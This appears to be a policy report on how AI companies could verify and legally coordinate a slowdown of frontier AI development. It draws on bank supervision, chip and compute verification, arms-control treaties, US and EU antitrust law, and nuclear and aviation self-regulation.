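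So far these evaluators study safety, and nobody has asked them to certify that a company is keeping to a limit on pace. Doing so in public would be hard, because evidence of how fast a company is moving could often help its competitors. One solution is for several companies to admit the same evaluator. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle tell each whether the other had kept an agreement without revealing how either trains its models. Both companies would then depend heavily on METR's competence and honesty.

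### Were bank examiners captured?

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks, and some of the evidence on them is discouraging. After the financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University reviewed supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners too deferential to the banks. One person told Beim that they had seen examiners captured by the banks within three weeks on the job. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades made through its London office, even though dozens of examiners were stationed at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports and that its regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs.

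Broader studies are more encouraging. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks were hiring regulators to reward leniency, more would have left when enforcement was lax. A more likely explanation is that strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The banks that received more attention held safer loans, and they grew and earned just as much.

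Supervision therefore seems to reduce risk on average, even though some examiners become too close to their banks. Examiners can also fail for reasons that have little to do with this closeness. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors noticed many of its problems but did not make the bank fix them in time. When it collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

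AI evaluators are more exposed to both problems because, as Karpf objected, they have no government enforcement behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions. However, METR, Apollo and Transluce will publish their reports, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential. Bank regulators also move lead examiners to a different bank every few years. AI evaluators could similarly rotate between companies, though few people have the necessary skills. OpenAI's rules already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally make an evaluator wait before taking a job at the company.

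### Counting chips and checking data centres

Evaluators can see only what a company shows them, and an American non-profit is unlikely to get a desk at a Chinese developer soon. Computing power is easier to check from outside because it needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. The main methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What exists | What is only proposed | What it would miss |
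|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, export licences and outside estimates of large data centres | A full international register with location checks | What the chips are doing |
| Reporting large training runs | A legal duty in the European Union | A worldwide duty, with inspectors to check the figures | Unreported runs, and research made up of many small ones |
| Checking what a data centre is doing | Companies' own logs | Chips or attached devices that produce evidence rivals can trust | Computers outside the system |

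Chips are a good place to start because so few companies make them. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, so inspectors could compare its production with what buyers declare. Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators track their own chips.

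Even a perfect count of chips would do little to show whether the leading American companies were complying, because they openly own so many. If a company has a million chips and a forbidden training run needs 50,000, the company could break the agreement using 5% of its chips while every chip stayed where it was registered.

Reports of training runs add some information about use. European law requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Inspectors can check such a figure against the hardware, because

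operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds.

A 60-day training run on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, takes about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run draws about 70 megawatts. A company that declared only a tenth as many operations for the same run would have to explain why it used so much electricity. But the chips would have used about as much electricity if they had spent those 60 days serving customers.

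To tell training from other work, inspectors need evidence from the computers themselves. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check that the results match. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and ten are false. Repeating 100 segments would catch at least one false one about 65% of the time, and repeating 300 would do so about 97% of the time. Inspectors can therefore detect false records without repeating the whole run, but these checks cover only the work the company has recorded.

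*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combined this approach with others in six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If each of three independent layers caught half of all violations, together they would catch seven in eight. The researchers thought governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but stressed that some of the technology had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

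Proposals from 2026 are less ambitious and could start sooner. Lifland wants companies to disclose how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and wants an outsider to confirm the figures. An evaluator embedded in a company could begin with its existing logs. annawang proposes a fingerprint of a model's weights, which would let an auditor confirm which version had completed its waiting period. Both ideas work best when the company is largely cooperative, because an auditor who sees only the computers it declares can't rule out that it has others.

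### What missile inspectors could count

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement about a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. By June 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

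Each side also stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, and the Americans installed X-ray equipment to tell them apart. This part of the treaty is the most like AI verification, because the inspectors had to distinguish permitted from banned products of the same plant without learning every secret of the design.

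Negotiations for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began in 1981, broke down in 1983 and resumed in 1985. The treaty also drew on earlier arms talks and more than two decades of satellite surveillance. AI companies that want a working verification system in 2027 have no comparable foundation, though they could reuse some of the treaty's techniques.

Pacing differs from the treaty mainly in what inspectors would count. The treaty banned certain types of missile entirely, so a single missile of those types was a violation. Pacing allows companies to keep training models up to some limit, so inspectors would have to measure amounts and judge purposes. A complete halt to frontier training would be more like the treaty in this respect, but it would also make cheating more tempting. Stopping work on a model is also easier to reverse than destroying a missile, because anyone with a copy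 of the model's weights can resume where the developer stopped.

The treaty's end is also a warning. Inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American intelligence considered the breach clear, but Russia denied it, and the two governments never settled the dispute. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Better methods leave little to count

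Better algorithms are the hardest improvements to check, because they let a company build a more capable model with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter as many in 16 months, so a fixed limit on operations would allow more and more capable models. Companies could lower the limit on a schedule, but the right schedule depends on how fast algorithms improve, and AI may be changing that rate.

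In Cotra's simplified calculation, three-quarters of progress now comes from better methods, so a perfectly verified freeze on the computing power used for training would directly remove only the remaining quarter.

Work on algorithms is partly visible, though, because the experiments need chips. This is a reason to cap the computing used for research rather than the size of the largest training runs. Such a cap would still miss an unusually good idea that came from a few small experiments, and nobody can know in advance how much progress a permitted amount of research will produce.

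Inspectors could also compare each model's performance with the computing power its company declared. If every company reported pretraining loss on a common test, a model that did much better than expected would need an explanation. The company might have found a better method or used more computing power than it declared. To show which, it would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to an evaluator, who would need to check the account with the people who did the work. At OpenAI, evaluators still can't read those people's messages or question them freely.

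## Does competition law allow AI companies to coordinate?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, is meant to stop rivals from making deals that leave customers worse off, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks like such a deal. In the United States, companies can share most safety research with little legal risk, but an agreement to slow down is hard to defend, even if everyone who signs it wants to prevent a catastrophe. If evaluators confirmed that several AI companies were keeping to an agreed limit, the evaluators' reports could be used as evidence against those companies in court.

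### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains the people who sign it, so courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are per se illegal, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court doesn't weigh the companies' reasons or the effects on the market. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. If two AI companies agreed to charge at least $25 a month so that both could afford more safety research, that would be price fixing, and their purpose would be no defence. If they instead jointly developed a test for biological weapons skills in AI models, and each decided alone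 what to do about the results, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably approve.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes that others will follow. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down, and judges can infer one from what competitors say and do.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. States and private parties can also sue, and Felstead notes that businesses and individuals bring most cases. Plaintiffs who win damages normally collect three times their actual loss (treble damages). Suppose a slowdown reduces the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year. The loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one participating company. A company's lawyers may therefore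 advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

### Why a pause resembles a limit on output

An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit how much they produce or develop, or what they make available. If three cement makers each agreed to shut down a kiln, cement would become scarcer and they could charge more for it. An agreed pause among AI companies has the same form, though a different purpose.

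A 1984 case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, shows how a court might avoid the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had limited how many football games its member universities could show on television. The Supreme Court wrote that limits on output are "ordinarily condemned" without further inquiry, but it applied the rule of reason because teams can't play football unless they agree on some things, such as the size of the field. The association still lost, because universities could play football without restricting broadcasts.

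AI companies could argue that their industry, like sports, needs some cooperation between competitors. The comparison supports common safety tests, which are a bit like agreed rules of play. It gives much less support to a pause, because the companies already make and sell models without one.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition was bad in their profession.

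The case for pacing depends on a very similar argument, that competition pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety. To succeed under the rule of reason, the companies would need to show that their agreement makes competition work better. They could show this for a common safety test whose results every company publishes, because customers struggle to judge how safe a model is and the results would help them compare products. An agreement to stop training is hard to defend this way.

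A badly designed bridge endangers the people near it, while an AI catastrophe could harm people all over the world who never bought the product. For this reason, Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. No court has yet ruled on such a pause, but existing precedents weigh against leniency. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for jointly delaying a new technology, pollution controls.

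### Which forms of cooperation carry the most risk?

Felstead's papers suggest roughly this order, from the safest form of cooperation to the riskiest:

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment in court | What could make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Lawful, because there is no agreement | Private talks about who will slow down and when |
| Shared safety research | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Exchanging prices, release dates or product plans |
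| Common standards | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Using the standard to shut out competitors |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test stops the others' work |
| Formal agreement to pause | Serious risk of per se illegality | Covering more products, or lasting longer than the danger |

Shared research on unreleased models is sensitive under competition law because a company may adjust its plans to what it learns about a rival's. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

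Companies have used standards bodies to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private standards association might approve plastic conduit for use in buildings. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and argued that plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. An AI standards body could shut out open-weight models in the same way if its founders controlled the vote, so a board with a majority of outsiders would reduce its legal risk as well as the risk of capture.

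Having an auditor sign a separate contract with each company may not solve the legal problem either. Courts can find a single conspiracy among companies that all deal with the same middleman if each joins because it knows the others are joining. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple. In the Alaga–Schuett scheme, company B promises the auditor that it will stop if company A's model fails. B is unlikely to promise that unless A has promised the same. Felstead still sees an arguable case for applying the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion.

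OpenAI's Charter raises a less obvious legal problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing with a safer project, but the other company would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance. Felstead points out that this acceptance could turn a lawful decision into an agreement between competitors to reduce output.

His most troubling point is that the features that make a pause work also prove that the companies have an agreement. A pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff could use the notices to show that rivals told one another when to stop, the inspectors' reports to establish the terms, and the penalties to show that the promises were binding. Price-fixing cartels hold together similarly, because each member expects the others to notice cheating and retaliate. Companies could reduce the legal risk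 by dropping these features, but then they would have little reason to trust one another.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying US subscribers and are asking for treble damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

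The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was an offer, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted by endorsing it the same day. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The confirmation came three days after the essay, when Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

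The plaintiffs also use the executives' caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. But people often ask whether something is legal because they want to obey the law, and if the plaintiffs' argument succeeds, it will discourage executives from discussing the law in public.

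The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. He seems to want someone other than the companies to regulate AI.

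The companies' best defence is probably that they never made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. Here the executives endorsed the same idea, which is more than parallel behaviour. But Musk could think that "Dario is right" without promising to do anything. The four companies had not settled how much to slow down or for how long. When OpenAI paused much of its work two days after the lawsuit, its main rivals did not match it. The weeks of private talks are a greater danger to the companies, because the plaintiffs could demand records of them if the judge lets the case proceed.

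Another defence covers requests to the government. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have been free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This protects most of what Amodei wrote about legislation, but it would not protect a private deal to slow down while the companies wait for Congress.

The companies could also argue that nobody has suffered a loss. The subscribers sued six days after the essay, so they can hardly have received a worse product by then, and to calculate damages they would have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been otherwise. But they don't need to prove a past loss to get an injunction, because courts can block threatened harm. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions by early December.

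In November, a different group of plaintiffs sued because the companies were not slowing down enough. Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

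The same warnings could help the plaintiffs in both lawsuits. If a judge ordered all five developers to stop, they could obey without conspiring. But if the companies settled the case by promising one another to slow down, the settlement could be an illegal agreement.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

In September, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Lehane told reporters that the company saw no need for a waiver, and cited the airline industry as an example of companies helping each other with safety, according to Claims Journal.

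OpenAI and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. Airlines share reports of accidents and near misses, much as AI companies exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, but airlines do not agree with each other to limit flights. OpenAI's view is reasonable for information about dangers and for common tests. An agreed limit on the pace of development would need the protection that Amodei asked for, and probably more than a waiver for conversations.

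In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, supports OpenAI's position. Miller argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, through several routes with different levels of protection and oversight.

Fear of competition law seems to have prevented some cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that members had to be cautious even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This seems to conflict with the OECD's report that three members were already using the Forum to block suspected copying.

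Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports the testimony and gives an example of cooperation that is harder to defend. Suppose several companies develop models good at hacking. If each company first gives its model only to trusted partners, Chinese developers will have less chance to copy it. But this fails if one company releases a similar model to everyone, so the companies would want to coordinate their releases. A court might call that a limit on output. The same problem arises if companies want to give the government more than the 30 days of pre-release access it has requested, but each fears falling behind.

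The article recommends an exemption that its two authors helped develop in an earlier form, and companies have their own reasons to blame antitrust law for their lack of cooperation. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating. An exemption would remove only the legal obstacle, so companies could still refuse to slow down.

### What could make coordination lawful?

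Encouragement from officials does not by itself exempt companies from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved of their joint buying programme, which kept up the price of petrol. The Supreme Court held that this would not give them immunity, because Congress had set out a formal approval procedure and they had not used it. The signatories of the White House Accord therefore can't assume that President Trump's support protects whatever they agree at their meetings.

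The formal routes differ in who has to act and how much they protect:

| Route | What it requires | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A statement by the Justice Department and the FTC | None | Possibly, but only against those agencies |
| Business review letter | A request by the companies and a favourable reply | None | Possibly, but only against the Justice Department |
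| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A contract for joint research and a notice to both agencies | Rule of reason and single damages | No |
| Defense Production Act | A formal agreement under government supervision | A defence for approved actions | Perhaps, but it fits poorly |
| New exemption | An act of Congress | A defence if companies meet its conditions | Yes, if Congress includes it |
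| Law that imposes the limit | An act of Congress | Strong protection for whatever the law requires | Yes |

Agency guidance is the easiest part of competition policy to change. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for projects they would not normally challenge. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent projects could replace it. Neither would have helped the leading AI developers much, because they have large market shares and few comparable rivals. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the American Action Forum, they asked the public in February 2026 for advice on a replacement.

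New guidelines could include a safety zone for AI research, or explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, and the next administration could withdraw them. The two agencies issued similar guidance in April 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed a formal exemption 20 months later.

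A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan. The three companies planning a Standards Authority could ask for such a letter about its rules. Replies often take months, which is too slow when a company has just discovered a dangerous flaw. But the delay is partly the government's choice. In March 2020, it promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days.

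The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and later expanded, already protects joint research. If companies sign a research contract and notify the agencies within 90 days, courts must apply the rule of reason, and a losing company pays only the actual damages. In the earlier example, damages would fall from $720 million to $240 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Felstead suggests that Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

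The act also covers standards organisations, as long as their procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. A Standards Authority that gave outsiders a real say could qualify. The protection would apply to the Authority itself but not automatically to its member companies.

AI companies could coordinate under the Defense Production Act without a new law. Section 708 lets the government organise voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence is threatened, provided the Attorney General finds that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The section is mainly about preparing for emergencies and increasing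 supply, so it suits a joint defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks better than a limit on AI development. Using it would also require an administration that considers the danger real.

The main proposal for a new exemption is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks. News reports have often described it as a bill about sharing information, but it would also allow companies to agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI in order to address a listed risk. These risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that makes another listed risk likely. A joint waiting period before companies use new models for research could therefore qualify.

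The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served another purpose. That could be difficult if, for example, a company joined a three-month delay because it was worried about a model's hacking skills, but an internal email showed that it also welcomed the chance to save $1 billion on computing. A court would have to decide whether the saving was an insubstantial part of the reason.

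The bill's safeguards for the public are weaker than they look. Companies must notify the government but do not need its approval, and the notices stay secret. The Justice Department can ask a court to stop a delay if the companies cannot prove their purpose, or if the delay would probably increase the risks overall. But customers and smaller competitors might not learn of the agreement in time to object. The bill also has no expiry date, unlike the temporary exemption Congress passed in 1998 for work on the Year 2000 computer problem.

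Claims Journal reported in mid-September that senators had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress does not appear to have enacted an exemption by early December.

A law that directly imposes the limit gives companies the clearest protection, but only for what the law requires. If Congress ordered a 60-day wait and the companies privately agreed on 90, they could still be sued over the extra 30 days.

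### Is an exemption a good idea?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Until Washington has better leadership, they want safety talks to go ahead under a structure that doesn't need an exemption. The Trump administration is also suspicious. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that request more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, after companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, the administration called the effort "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

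A voluntary slowdown by the leading AI companies would give their competitors time to catch up. The accusation that the leaders want to shut out competition makes more sense if they also get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A more direct worry is that slowing down together would save the leaders money. Suppose three companies each spend an extra $10 billion a year only to keep up with the other two. If all three stop, they save $30 billion a year and may keep roughly the same customers, who pay the same price for worse models than they would otherwise have had. Companies could want this even if AI were safe. An exemption from competition law should therefore require them to show a specific danger and let someone independent end the slowdown once the danger has passed.

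For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber published selected answers without names and did not say how many people held each view, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how widely experts share them.

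One expert warned that companies have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, as the steel conduit makers did. Another thought Congress was unlikely to write a sensible exemption, and wished they had more confidence in the current agencies. A third argued that the leading developers had already shown that safety does not guide their incentives, and preferred regulation in advance to any agreement between companies. At least one respondent wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, because tolerating it informally would be a "slippery slope".

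The expert who gave the sharpest answer cited the *Professional Engineers* case. The expert argued that the Supreme Court may have barred agencies from approving a slowdown because its safety benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to make that comparison. If they did approve one on those grounds, other industries could ask for the same treatment in the name of jobs or the environment. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law.

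That preference works for shared research and testing, where companies mostly need reassurance, but not for an agreed slowdown. If the expert is right about the *Professional Engineers* case, guidance cannot protect such an agreement from private lawsuits, because the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court. People who want a slowdown without an exemption therefore need either a law that imposes it or companies that each slow down on their own.

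### European competition law

The European Union's main rule against anticompetitive agreements, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, specifically forbids those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to limit AI progress fits that description even more closely than it fits the Sherman Act. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission accepted other parts of the companies' cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

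The main difference from American law is that any kind of agreement can in principle qualify for an exception under Article 101. Companies must show that their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. AI companies could present evidence that a pause meets these conditions, whereas an American court applying the per se rule would not consider such evidence. The companies would have trouble arguing that slower development promotes technical progress, though a pause that prevented a disaster might do so in the long run.

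European law also applies to American companies when their agreements affect customers in Europe. An exemption from Congress would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

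## How well have other industries policed their own safety?

Companies in other dangerous industries have worked together on safety for decades, and competition law has not stopped them. American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, airlines pool their reports of near misses, and chemical companies follow a common code. Safety improved in all three industries, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from cooperation.

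### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. The accident killed nobody, but it frightened the public and showed utilities that one company's mistake could threaten them all. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that sets standards for running plants and checks whether its members meet them. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

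The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes a description by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) of its own work. Each plant receives either a full peer review or a smaller visit about every two years. A full review team has typically had 18 to 25 experts. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training, radiation protection and management. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. Many of the inspectors come from other utilities. INPO expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

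INPO does not make its scores public, but once a year it shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The chief executive whose plant ranks last has to sit in the room with peers who could suffer from an accident there.

Besides embarrassing a utility, a bad evaluation can raise a plant's insurance premiums, because INPO passes its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together. If a utility still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's board and eventually suspend its INPO membership.

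The NRC backs this system with its legal power to close a plant. INPO normally leaves utilities to report their own violations of federal rules, but makes sure the NRC learns of them if a utility doesn't report them. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

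American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1979. The average reactor produced about 56% of its maximum output in 1980. By the end of 2024, the median plant was capable of producing more than 93%, though this is a slightly different measure. Radiation doses and workplace accidents were also near record lows by then. Emergency shutdowns reached a record low before rising in late 2023. No other American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown.

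In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth history of these changes, Rees considers INPO a surprising success of self-regulation. The title describes the executives' position, since each company's future depended on how well the others ran their plants. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every utility joined, leaving researchers no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities had a financial reason to improve safety, since a safer plant usually makes more money. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of unplanned shutdown costs its owner $960,000 in sales.

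INPO's worst known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The NRC had let the plant postpone the inspection that led to the discovery. In 2006, the plant's operator paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over misleading information its staff had given the NRC.

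In response to such cases, INPO began sending specialists in 2003 to look for this kind of corrosion, and it issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). But peer inspectors had missed a serious danger at a plant they visited regularly, and their reports are confidential, so the public could not judge their work. INPO argues that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read the reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), which often criticises the industry, reviewed two decades of poor safety culture at American plants and credited the NRC with making many owners correct it, which is another reason not to give INPO all the credit.

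### Aviation

Two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA plane off Long Island, killed 340 people. The following February, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal. Its members include airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

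The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began by studying past accidents. One group of experts worked out what had gone wrong, and another chose remedies that airlines could adopt voluntarily. *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, credits these joint teams with helping to change how the industry works.

As crashes became rarer, CAST came to rely more on data from ordinary flights. Pilots can report their own mistakes, usually without punishment, and airlines contribute flight data without the names of the crew. If ten airlines each have one plane descend too low on the way into the same airport, each may blame its own pilot, but by pooling their data they can see that something is wrong with the approach.

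Whether CAST met its target depends on the measure. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the official goal counted fatal accidents per million flight hours. The rate of fatal accidents had fallen by about 65% by the September 2007 deadline, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007), so the industry missed the target. But FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that "fatality risk" fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

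Fatality risk weights each crash by the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills everyone counts as one planeload and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. If an industry goes from ten crashes that kill everyone to five that each kill a fifth of the people on board, the number of fatal accidents falls by 50%, but fatality risk falls by 90%, from ten planeloads to one. The difference matters because most serious accidents are survivable. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that total only 13.9 planeloads.

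Fatality risk is a sensible measure for passengers, who care about their own chance of dying. But an industry that can choose between two measures can more easily claim success, so AI companies should agree on a measure before the results come in.

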